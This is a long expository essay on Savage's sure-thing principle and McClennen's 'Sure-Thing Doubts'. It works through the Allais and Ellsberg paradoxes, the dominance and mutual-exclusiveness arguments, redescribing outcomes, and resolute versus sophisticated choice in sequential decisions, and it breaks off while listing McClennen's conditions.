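# McClennen's "Sure-Thing Doubts" and the case against Savage's sure-thing principle

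## The sure-thing principle, the Allais choices and McClennen's question

The sure-thing principle is an axiom of decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it believes and wants. The American statistician Leonard Savage introduced it in the early 1950s as one of several conditions on preference from which he derived the rule that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Roughly, an agent comparing two options should ignore any circumstance in which both lead to the same result. Much of modern economics and Bayesian statistics rests on the axiom, and critics have attacked it from the start. In 1983 the philosopher Edward McClennen published "Sure-Thing Doubts", in which he asks what reason a rational agent has to obey it.

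### Acts, states and expected utility

In Savage's framework a state is a description of the world full enough to fix what each option would lead to. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every possible state. A set of states is an event, such as "the Republican wins". Suppose an act f yields outcome x₁ if event E₁ occurs, x₂ if E₂ occurs, and so on up to Eₙ. Its expected utility, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives, is

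EU(f) = p(E₁)u(x₁) + p(E₂)u(x₂) + … + p(Eₙ)u(xₙ)

where p measures how probable the agent takes each event to be and u measures how much the agent values each outcome.

Savage derived p and u from preferences between acts. He proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, then some p and some u exist for which the agent weakly prefers f to g (written f ≽ g, meaning that the agent prefers f or is indifferent) exactly when EU(f) is at least as great as EU(g). Anyone who accepts the axioms as demands of rationality must therefore accept expected utility too, so a critic of expected utility needs to say which axiom is wrong. The first axiom, P1, requires that the agent can rank all acts in a single consistent order. The second, P2, is the formal version of the sure-thing principle, and it contributes the most to getting from a ranking to expected-utility maximisation.

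### From the businessman to the axiom

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, introduced P2 with a story. A businessman is considering buying a piece of property and believes that the outcome of the next presidential election bears on whether it is a good buy. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was. He concludes that he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic "that finds such ready acceptance", except perhaps the assumption that preferences form an ordering.

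The story is persuasive, but it is not yet an axiom, because it concerns what the businessman would prefer if he *knew* something, and Savage's formal language contains only acts, states, outcomes and preferences. Savage therefore had to define what it means to prefer f to g given an event E. He argued that, on any reasonable reading, this preference cannot depend on what f and g yield outside E. So we can change the acts outside E so that they agree there, and then see which of the changed acts the agent prefers. The acts can be made to agree in many ways, and P2 is the assumption that the agent's preference is the same whichever way we use, so the definition gives a single answer.

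Let (f, h) stand for the act that yields whatever f yields if E occurs and whatever h yields if it does not. P2 concerns four such acts:

| Act | If E occurs | If E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| (f, h) | as f | as h |
| (g, h) | as g | as h |
| (f, k) | as f | as k |
| (g, k) | as g | as k |

The axiom says that, for any acts f, g, h and k and any event E,

(f, h) ≽ (g, h) if and only if (f, k) ≽ (g, k).

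Within each pair the right-hand column is the same, and P2 forbids the agent to let its contents affect the preference.

The businessman compares two acts, buying and not buying. Pawitan and Lee (2021) point out in *On rereading Savage* that his story therefore illustrates dominance, which says that an act at least as good in every case is at least as good overall. They illustrate P2 with a race between horses A, B and C. In the first pair of bets, one pays $100 if A wins and the other pays $100 if B wins. In the second pair, one pays $100 if A or C wins and the other pays $100 if B or C wins. The second pair adds the same prize to both bets, $100 if C wins, so an agent who prefers the bet on A in the first pair must prefer the bet on A or C in the second. P2 thus requires two separate decisions to be consistent, whereas the businessman faces only one decision.

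Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, distinguish two readings of "knowing that E occurs", and the gap between the businessman's story and P2 depends on which is meant. On the first, the election result settles exactly what the businessman will get from buying. He is then comparing outcomes, and his reasoning supports a different axiom of Savage's, P3, by which the ranking of outcomes stays the same whatever event occurs. On the second, the result leaves him with further uncertainty, about rents for instance, so he is still comparing gambles in each case. This second kind of case-by-case reasoning is equivalent to P2 when it is generalised to any division of the states into events and preference "given" an event is understood in Savage's way. Decision theorists commonly regard P2 as far more open to dispute than dominance between outcomes, and the businessman's story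 is ambiguous between the two. Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, likewise concludes that P2 is strictly stronger than the principle Savage set out to capture.

### Independence

When the agent knows the probabilities, as with dice or a fair lottery, theorists usually work with a related axiom called independence. Take three gambles g1, g2 and g3, and any probability p greater than zero. Independence says that g1 ≽ g2 exactly when a p chance of g1 with a 1 − p chance of g3 is weakly preferable to a p chance of g2 with a 1 − p chance of g3. According to Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern relied on the condition in their 1944 utility theory without stating it. It first appeared in print in 1950, in papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash, and by 1952 Savage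 had reworked it into the sure-thing principle.

For known probabilities the two axioms are equivalent, though Fishburn and Wakker warn that the link is less elementary than sometimes thought. One direction is easy. If the preference between the mixtures always follows the preference between g1 and g2, then replacing g3 cannot change it, which is what P2 requires. The other direction requires more than P2, because P2 applies only to preferences between mixtures, not to the preference between g1 and g2 on their own.

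Equal chances show where the help comes from. Suppose the agent weakly prefers a coin-toss between g1 and g3 to a coin-toss between g2 and g3. P2 allows us to replace g3 on both sides, first with g1 and then with g2:

½g1 + ½g1 ≽ ½g2 + ½g1

½g1 + ½g2 ≽ ½g2 + ½g2

The right side of the first line and the left side of the second contain the same gambles with the same chances. If the agent cares only about outcomes and their probabilities, these are the same lottery, and g1 ≽ g2 follows by transitivity. The same steps, starting from a strict preference for the g2 mixture, give the converse. P2 alone does not imply that the agent cares only about outcomes and their probabilities.

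### The Allais choices

The best-known challenge to both axioms comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who asked people to make two choices. The first is between

- Gamble 1: $1 million for certain
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

and the second is between

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

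Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. Savage, whose version halves the prizes, gave a fair account of why. In the first choice, a chance at a very large fortune does not seem worth even a small risk of losing a large one already in hand. In the second, the chances of winning are nearly equal, so people choose the bigger prize.

To see the conflict with P2, let a draw from 100 numbered tickets settle all four gambles:

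| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Let E be the event that one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up. If E occurs, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 pays the same as Gamble 4. If E does not occur, Gambles 1 and 2 both pay $1 million, and Gambles 3 and 4 both pay nothing. The gambles therefore fit the pattern of P2, under which an agent who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, and the popular pair of choices violates this requirement.

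Nor can any assignment of utilities rescue the pair. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0),

and taking 0.89 u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0),

and taking 0.89 u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m).

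The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. This holds even if the fifth million means less to people than the first, since u can already reflect that.

This argument depends on how the prizes are assigned to tickets. Allais stated only probabilities, and the same gambles could be run with a different assignment, for example with Gamble 4 paying out on tickets 91 to 100. The rows would then no longer line up, and P2 would not rule out the Allais choices without the further assumption that only outcomes and their probabilities matter. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty*, a 1987 paper on the quarrel between Allais and Savage, proposes moving the debate to that assumption and to transitivity.

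### Savage's change of mind

In May 1952, Savage was presenting his axioms at a symposium in Paris when Allais put the two choices to him over lunch. Savage gave the popular answers, Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, against his own theory. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) retell the episode in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*.

He admitted this in his book and added that he still felt "an intuitive attraction to those preferences". But he had come to compare the gambles using the ticket table. If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, he reasoned, it makes no difference which gamble he chose, in either situation. So he concentrated on tickets 1 to 11, where the two situations are identical. In both, he had to decide whether to give up a guaranteed fortune for ten chances in eleven of one five times as large. He found that he would not, as a matter of what he called purely personal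 taste. He therefore kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. P2 did not require that particular switch, since someone with a bolder taste could have satisfied the axiom equally well by keeping Gamble 4 and giving up Gamble 1.

Savage said that in switching he had "corrected an error", and he compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trivial to the man. He then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

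Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1988), in *Questionable rules of rationality*, suspect that Savage has this backwards. He can call his first answer an error only if he already takes the theory as his standard, and the Allais choices put the theory's standing in doubt. They say he relies on the rule of maximising expected utility, which seems slightly inaccurate, since Savage calculates no utilities in this passage and describes his reasoning as repeated use of the sure-thing principle. But their objection is a good one when applied to that principle. The table shows that the choice makes no difference if ticket 50 comes up, but inferring that one should therefore attend only to tickets 1 to 11 just applies P2 again. Someone who likes Gamble 1 because it guarantees a fortune can accept the fact and reject the inference, because the guarantee depends on all 100 tickets.

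Dietrich and his co-authors judge Savage more favourably, but on a different question. They start from the philosopher John Broome's doubt that people can reason their way into being rational merely by believing that rationality requires something of them. In their reconstruction, Savage begins with a gut preference for Gamble 4. Looking at the table, he finds that he prefers Gamble 3 assuming that one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, and is indifferent assuming that none of them does. He moves directly from these attitudes to an overall preference for Gamble 3, by a rule that seems right to him and without relying on any belief about what rationality requires. His preference for Gamble 4 then fades, much as Savage said one of his preferences would fade whenever he noticed that they were circular.

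This clears Savage of one kind of circularity. It also shows how much depends on the rule seeming right to the person who uses it. Dietrich and colleagues say explicitly that the principle's normative force is not their subject. They also find a gap in the comparison with the car radio. Allais's wording makes it natural to compare a 90% chance of getting nothing with an 89% chance, while the ticket table makes it natural to compare a 1% chance with no chance. Savage never explains why the second comparison is correct and the first is a mistake.

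### The question of "Sure-Thing Doubts"

McClennen was an American philosopher of rational choice, best known for *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), in which he set out his theory of resolute choice. "Sure-Thing Doubts" appeared in *Foundations of Utility and Risk Theory with Applications* (Stigum and Wenstøp 1983), a volume of papers from a conference held in Oslo in June 1982. One part of the volume is headed "Arguments Against Expected Utility". The paper reached a wider readership in Gärdenfors and Sahlin's anthology *Decision, probability, and utility* (1988), where it comes directly after Savage's pages on Allais and before a paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

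Kahneman and Tversky attack expected utility as a description of how people choose. McClennen asks whether the sure-thing principle is justified, and counting how many people pick Gambles 1 and 4 can't settle that. Savage also distinguished the two questions. He allowed that his axioms could be read as a crude psychological theory, but he wanted to use them "to police my own decisions for consistency". For that purpose, common violations don't discredit the axioms, just as common mistakes in arithmetic don't discredit arithmetic.

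Savage imagined someone who seldom makes mistakes in logic but finds that the axioms offend his taste, and who prefers to follow his taste. "I don't see how I could really controvert him," Savage wrote, and offered his own introspection in reply. He also held that anyone whose preferences still conflict with the sure-thing principle after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle. Allais's sympathisers say that they are in that position. To persuade them, an argument would have to start from something they already accept and lead to P2. McClennen examines four lines of argument that defenders of the principle have offered and finds none of them sufficient.

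## The arguments from dominance and from mutually exclusive outcomes

McClennen concluded that the "sure-thing cornerstone" of modern utility theory is "less secure than one would like", a phrase Gärdenfors and Sahlin quote when introducing the 1988 reprint. This claim is modest because even if every argument for P2 fails, P2 may still be true, and people who pick Gambles 1 and 4 may still be choosing badly.

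The simplest defence is that P2 is obviously correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Savage and the economists Paul Samuelson and John Harsanyi, and refers readers to McClennen's paper for discussion. Intuition deserves some weight, since justification has to stop somewhere, but intuitions conflict here. The axiom seems right when stated in general terms, yet the Allais choices also seem right when one faces them, and Savage himself found both appealing. The ambiguity in the businessman's story also makes it unclear whether the favourable intuition is about P2.

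### The dominance argument

A stronger defence would derive P2 from dominance. Suppose an agent weakly prefers (f, h) to (g, h). The argument that the agent must also weakly prefer (f, k) to (g, k) goes as follows:

1. (f, h) and (g, h) differ only if E occurs, so the agent's preference shows that f is at least as good as g given E.
2. If E does not occur, (f, k) and (g, k) yield the same thing, so neither is better.
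3. An act that is at least as good as another if E occurs, and at least as good if E does not occur, is at least as good overall.
4. Therefore (f, k) is at least as good as (g, k).

How safe premise 3 is depends on how much uncertainty remains once the agent knows whether E occurs, even though the premise sounds undeniable. If the agent then knows exactly what each act yields, premise 3 follows from statewise dominance. Under this rule, one act is better than another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in some state that is not virtually impossible. Hardly anyone who makes the Allais choices wants to reject that rule.

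In the Allais gambles, however, E is the event that one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn, and even if E occurs, Gamble 2 could pay either nothing or $5 million. Statewise dominance cannot rank Gamble 1 against Gamble 2, because Gamble 1 pays more on ticket 1 and Gamble 2 pays more on tickets 2 to 11. The argument establishes P2 only if premise 3 also covers events that leave the agent facing a gamble, and statewise dominance does not justify the premise for those events.

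McClennen separated the corresponding cases for known probabilities in *The independence principle*, a chapter of his 1990 book. He stated the general axiom and a special case, "independence for sure outcomes", in which the outcomes the agent compares carry no risk of their own. The special case requires someone who prefers $20 to $10 to prefer an 80% chance of $20 to an 80% chance of $10 when the other 20% brings the same prize either way. Statewise dominance is enough to justify this if the same tickets decide both lotteries, but not if two further gambles take the place of the $20 and the $10.

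### An agent who respects dominance and violates P2

A worked case proves that the gap is real. The case uses a rule that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends as rational, risk-weighted expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia sets it out, the agent lists a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and values the gamble at

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each step up in utility, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that far. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it, so the agent gives extra weight to how things go in the worse states.

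Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p². The four Allais gambles then have these values:

| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 for certain | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | (0.99² × 1) + (0.10² × 1) | 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

The agent violates P2 by preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, but she never violates statewise dominance. If one act does at least as well as another in every state, its chance of reaching any given level of utility is at least as high. Since p² rises with p, each step up in utility gets at least as much weight, so the act's value is at least as high. If the act does strictly better in some state with positive probability, its value is strictly higher.

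Two changes turn Gamble 1 into Gamble 2. Cutting the prize on ticket 1 from $1 million to nothing lowers the gamble's value by 0.0199, and raising the prize on tickets 2 to 11 to $5 million adds 0.01. The same changes turn Gamble 3 into Gamble 4. The raise again adds 0.01, but the cut lowers the value by only 0.0021. This difference produces the violation. The cut has more than nine times the effect in the first pair because it creates the only losing ticket in the gamble, whereas Gamble 3 already has 89.

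A defender of the dominance argument can still object to her preferences. If she knew that E had occurred, meaning that one of tickets 1 to 11 had come up, Gamble 2 would give her ten chances in eleven of $5 million. That is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for Gamble 1, so she would choose Gamble 2. If she knew that E had not occurred, she would be indifferent. Yet she prefers Gamble 1 when she does not know whether E has occurred. This looks like the businessman refusing to buy a property he would want whoever won the election. Whether it is a mistake depends on whether premise 3 holds for events that leave a gamble unresolved.

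### Dominance over events

Baccelli and Hartmann state the stronger premise exactly. They divide the states into events and, for each event, compare f with g after replacing both acts with some third act h everywhere outside that event. If f is at least as good in every comparison, then f is at least as good as g. This condition, called event dominance here, makes precise the case-by-case reasoning behind P2 and is equivalent to P2 for any agent with a complete and transitive ordering.

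The proof that event dominance implies P2 is short. Suppose (f, h) ≽ (g, h), and consider (f, k) and (g, k). Replacing both acts by h outside E gives (f, h) and (g, h), and the agent weakly prefers the first by assumption. Replacing both by h on E gives the same act, which yields h if E occurs and k otherwise, and no act is worse than itself. So (f, k) is at least as good in both comparisons, and event dominance gives (f, k) ≽ (g, k). Savage had already proved the converse. If f is changed into g one event at a time, P2 implies that no change makes the act better, so f is at least as good as g by transitivity.

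An equivalence does not by itself make an argument worthless, since a new formulation may reveal a reason that the old one hid. Baccelli and Hartmann think that conditions of this kind look most normatively attractive when stated as dominance. The question is whether event dominance is attractive in its own right or only because it closely resembles statewise dominance.

Another of their results, which splits P2 into two parts, helps to answer this. One part is a basic condition that statewise dominance also implies. The other concerns conflicts, where f does better than g in one part of E and worse in another. It requires that, however the agent settles such a conflict, the settlement not depend on what the acts yield outside E. Statewise dominance applies only when one act does at least as well as the other in every state, so it has no bearing on conflicts. Given Savage's other axioms,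 his theorem requires only the part about conflicts.

The Allais gambles contain this kind of conflict, with ticket 1 on one side and tickets 2 to 11 on the other. An agent can accept statewise dominance and still reject P2. A defender of P2 may object that she has already agreed to judge each state on its own and has no good reason to stop there, but statewise dominance only covers cases where the same act is better in every state. She doesn't need to decide how much weight each state gets in those cases, so it doesn't matter if the weights depend on the whole gamble. When different acts are better in different states, she has to weigh the states, and a risk-weighting agent denies that a state's weight is independent of what happens in the others. Event dominance is a natural way to think through a decision, and it may be correct, but it assumes this independence, so it gives her no reason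 to change her mind that P2 didn't already give.

Baccelli and Hartmann point out that neither P2 nor statewise dominance implies the other, so it would be misleading to describe P2 as statewise dominance with something added. Someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses if it rains, and sunglasses to an umbrella if it doesn't, can satisfy P2 while violating their version of statewise dominance, which requires outcomes to be ranked the same way in every event.

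### Samuelson's argument from mutual exclusiveness

The risk-weighting agent lets the value of a prize on one ticket depend on the prizes on other tickets. Samuelson thought he had a reason why a rational agent could not do this. He was initially a severe critic of expected utility theory, according to Moscati (2016) in *Retrospectives*. Fishburn and Wakker report that Savage changed Samuelson's mind in 1950, at first with an argument about how a bookmaker could exploit people who violate the theory. That summer Samuelson found a reason he considered more convincing, which he credited in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952) to "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'".

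In the economic theory of consumption, goods can be complements or substitutes. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, while apples may be worth less to someone who already has plenty of pears. It would therefore be absurd to demand that a preference between two baskets never depend on the goods they share. Someone who prefers a pair of gloves to a left shoe, for example, may reverse that preference when both baskets also contain the right shoe. Yet this demand has the same mathematical form as P2, as Fishburn and Wakker note, so a defender of P2 has to explain why the condition is reasonable for gambles when it is plainly unreasonable for shopping.

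Samuelson's explanation is that an agent gets all the goods in a basket but only one of the outcomes of a gamble. The argument assumes that one thing can affect the value of another only if the agent gets both. So no outcome of a gamble can affect the value of any other, and changing an outcome that two gambles share cannot change which gamble is better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made the same point in 1944, writing that between exclusive alternatives "no possibility of complementarity and the like exists".

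*The Early Debates*, a page on the HET Website about the history of economic thought, uses an example to correct a common misreading of independence. One travel agency gives away tickets to Paris and another gives away tickets to London. Both then announce a 20% chance that the customer will get vouchers for London theatres instead of the flight. Under independence, the vouchers should not make the London agency more attractive, because the customer never gets both the vouchers and a trip to London. Independence still allows theatre tickets and trips to London to be complements for someone who has both.

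Samuelson's argument answers that misreading, but it has a gap as an argument for P2, because the value of an outcome differs from its contribution to the value of a gamble. The agent with r(p) = p² assigns $1 million a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0 in all four Allais gambles. She can agree with Samuelson that the prizes on tickets 12 to 100 don't affect how much she would enjoy a million dollars from ticket 1, but they do affect how much a loss on ticket 1 lowers the value of the whole gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Samuelson and the philosopher John Broome the worry that people who reject P2 will evaluate outcomes inconsistently, but this agent evaluates each outcome the same way in every gamble.

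### Ellsberg's urn

An example that the American economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 puts more pressure on the first premise. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the agent considers four bets on its colour:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | prize | nothing | nothing | 1/3 |
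| Black | nothing | prize | nothing | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | prize | nothing | prize | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | nothing | prize | prize | 2/3 |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. In both cases they choose the bet with known odds. P2 forbids this combination because the bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, and the other pair differs from them only in paying the prize on yellow. No probabilities can explain both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite.

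No ball is both black and yellow, so the prizes on the two colours are mutually exclusive, as Samuelson's argument requires, but they still interact. Adding a prize on yellow to the bet on black turns an unknown chance of winning into a known chance of two in three, while adding the same prize to the bet on red turns a known chance into an unknown one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia works through the case with Choquet expected utility, a theory in which the weights of events need not add up as probabilities do. It gives red a weight of 1/3, black and yellow 1/9 each, "red or yellow" 4/9, and "black or yellow" 2/3. If the prize is worth 1, the four bets in the table are worth 1/3, 1/9, 4/9 and 2/3, in that order. Adding the prize on yellow therefore adds 1/9 to the value of the bet on red and 5/9 to the value of the bet on black. The prizes on black and yellow are together worth three times the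 sum of their separate values. Economists would call two goods with this property complements.

This does not prove that it is rational to care about known odds, and the philosophers who hold that there is no good practical reason to dislike unknown odds may be right. But Samuelson's argument was supposed to make that debate unnecessary by showing that when outcomes are mutually exclusive, the agent has nothing to care about except each outcome separately. Ellsberg's urn shows that the agent can also care about the odds of the bet as a whole. In the Allais choices, the agent can also care about the guarantee of a fortune. To derive P2, Samuelson needs the further premise that a rational agent gives no weight to such features, and anyone who rejects P2 will reject that premise too.

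### Putting the feature into the outcome

Defenders of P2 can reply without calling these concerns irrational. They say that anything the agent cares about belongs in the description of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Broome among the philosophers who have argued this way, and he also wrote an essay titled *Rationality and the sure-thing principle* (1991).

HET Website's travel agency example shows why the reply deserves to be taken seriously. Suppose that customers who don't win the trip see a film set in Paris instead. A customer who hoped to go to Paris may watch it with regret, while a customer of the London agency may enjoy it. Someone who prefers Paris to London might therefore choose the London agency. If both agencies show the film on the same draws, and "watching the film" counts as a single outcome, this choice violates statewise dominance as well as independence. Critics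 of P2 who want to keep statewise dominance must also say that watching the film after missing Paris is a different outcome from watching it after missing London.

Redescribing the outcomes in the same way removes the conflict in the Allais case. On ticket 1, Gamble 2 now yields "$0, having passed up a certain million", while Gamble 4 still yields plain $0. The two gambles now differ inside E, so the four gambles don't fit the pattern of P2 and the popular choices don't violate it. In 2017, Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson built a general theory on this idea, in which the value of getting nothing can depend on what the agent would have got by choosing differently.

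The redescription has to match something real, though, and the utilities it requires may be implausible. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, an expected-utility maximiser prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 only if "$0, having passed up a certain million" has a utility below −9. Regret would then have to be more than nine times as bad as winning a million is good. If the utility of $5 million is only 1.2, the regretted outcome needs a utility below only −1, which is easier to believe. An agent who gives extra weight to the worse states might feel no regret, and then the redescription fits her choices by attributing to her a feeling she doesn't have. Richard Pettigrew has argued that expected utility theory can still capture such agents' preferences, but Buchak denies it.

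The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the philosopher James Dreier with a more general worry, that redescription makes the theory trivial. If any difference between two situations may count as a difference in outcome, a defender can redescribe every apparent violation until it disappears. In the extreme case, each outcome includes the act that produced it. Two different acts then never yield the same outcome, so P2 never applies to a choice between them, and no choice can violate it.

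Redescription also creates a technical problem, which Broome himself raised. Savage's agent must rank every act, and any assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act. If "$0 and disappointed at just missing $5 million" is an outcome, some act yields it in every state. But that act offers no chance of winning $5 million, so the agent could not be disappointed at just missing it. The agent must therefore have preferences about something that could never happen.

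Broome answers the worry about triviality by restricting redescription. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. P2 then rules out some preferences again, but we can't tell which until we have decided which differences it is rational to care about. If it is rational to care whether one passed up a guaranteed million, people who make the Allais choices for that reason comply with P2. If it isn't, they violate P2, but the case against them then depends on the judgement that this difference should not matter to them, and P2 does not support that judgement.

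## The argument from sequential choice, and resolute choice

The dominance argument relied on a premise that the risk-weighting agent has no reason to accept. Another defence of P2 concerns choices made in stages. According to this defence, anyone who makes the Allais choices will sometimes form a plan and then abandon it, even though nothing has happened that the plan did not allow for.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave a well-known version of the argument in 1968. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* sets it out in detail. An agent draws a ball from an urn containing 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, she gets some prize Q. If it is white, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 she has to announce what she will choose if the ball is white. At 9:00 she draws a white ball,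 and at 9:05 she chooses.

Raiffa asked her whether her choice between the million and the gamble would depend on what Q was, and whether her announcement at 8:55 would differ from her choice at 9:05. Most people want to answer no to both, but then they can't make the Allais choices. The announcement is a choice between Gambles 1 and 2 if Q is $1 million, and between Gambles 3 and 4 if Q is nothing. If she answers no to both questions, her announcement has to match her choice at 9:05, which is the same whatever Q is, so she can't announce the million in one case and the gamble in the other.

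### The two-stage tree

Let Q be $1 million, and use the numbered tickets again. There is an 89% chance that one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, in which case the agent gets $1 million without having to choose. Otherwise she chooses between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Planning to take the million amounts to choosing Gamble 1, and planning to gamble amounts to choosing Gamble 2. Before the draw, the risk-weighting agent values Gamble 1 at 1 and Gamble 2 at 0.9901, so she plans to take the million. But once one of tickets 1 to 11 has come up, she values the 10/11 chance of $5 million at about 1.65 and the million at 1, so she prefers to gamble. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities plans to gamble and does so, because she values Gamble 2 at 1.09 before the draw and the 10/11 chance of $5 million at about 1.82 after it.

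Other people who make the Allais choices might prefer the million at the later point. They would follow their plan in this tree, but not in the matching tree in which tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. There they would plan to gamble, because they prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, but then take the million. Whichever option the agent prefers at the later point, she will depart from her plan in one of the two trees. Lotito credits this generalisation to the economist Mark Machina.

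### Three ways through the tree

In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz distinguished two ways of handling such a conflict, and McClennen later added a third. The differences between the three are clearer if, before the draw, the agent can also pay $5,000 to bind herself to take the million. Suppose utility rises linearly from $0 to $1 million, so that the fee lowers her utility by 0.005.

A myopic chooser ignores the fact that she will later change her mind. She plans to take the million, sees no reason to pay for a commitment, and gambles if one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up. (Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this naive choice, and keeps "myopic" for someone who treats each choice as the only one she will ever make.)

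A sophisticated chooser predicts that she will gamble, so she rules out the plan to take the million without a commitment. That leaves Gamble 2, worth 0.9901 to her, and the commitment, worth 0.995. She pays the $5,000, and would have paid up to $9,900.

A resolute chooser adopts the plan she ranks highest, turns down the offer and takes the million when she gets there.

| Chooser | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Value before the draw |
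|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | $0 | $5 million | $1 million | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | $995,000 | $995,000 | $995,000 | 0.995 |
| Resolute | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |

The sophisticated chooser who buys the commitment ends up $5,000 poorer than the resolute one on every ticket. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, would class her purchase with resolute choice, because it secures the plan she really prefers. But the commitment she buys is one of the options in the decision tree, and she picks it because it is the best plan she expects to carry out.

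She can lose in this way even if nobody is selling commitments. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, builds an example from Ellsberg's urn and a fair coin. If the small bonus in his example is $1, one option pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black or the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The chance of winning the $100 is one in three, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. The agent's other option is to see the coin first. After heads, she chooses between a bet that pays $100 on red and a bet that pays $2 for certain, plus $100 on black. After tails, she has the same choice with yellow in place of black.

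Betting on black after heads and on yellow after tails would pay $1 more than the first option whatever happened. But an agent who dislikes unknown odds will bet on red once the coin has landed. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would do this, which would give her a one-in-three chance of $100. The first option offers the same chance plus $1, so she takes it, although the black-and-yellow plan would have paid more in every state.

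Myopic choosers can also lose for certain. In an example from McClennen's 1990 book, which Lotito works through, the agent prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Her first option is a 34% chance of $2,401, with $1 otherwise. Her second is a 34% chance of getting to choose between the sure $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise. The myopic chooser takes the second option, planning to try for the $2,500, but takes the sure $2,400 when she gets to choose. If the same draw decides both options, she always ends up with $1 less than the first option would have given her. The sophisticated chooser takes the first option, and the resolute chooser takes the second and tries for the $2,500 as planned.

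Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, shows that every violation of independence produces some case in which the agent prefers to avoid free information. Suppose she can choose between Gambles 1 and 2 immediately, or first learn whether one of tickets 1 to 11 has come up. If she learns that it has, she will gamble. Learning therefore leads to Gamble 2, so she would rather stay ignorant and take Gamble 1. Wakker's proof assumes that at the later point she chooses whatever she would then prefer in isolation, and that she cannot settle her choice beforehand. A resolute chooser could accept the information and still take the million.

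### How independence follows

The tree can be turned into a proof. McClennen isolated three conditions on choice in stages which together imply independence:

- Plan reduction: the agent ranks plans only by the outcomes and probabilities they lead to.
- Dynamic consistency: at each later point she chooses what her adopted plan prescribed for that point.
- Separability: at each point she chooses as if the tree began there.

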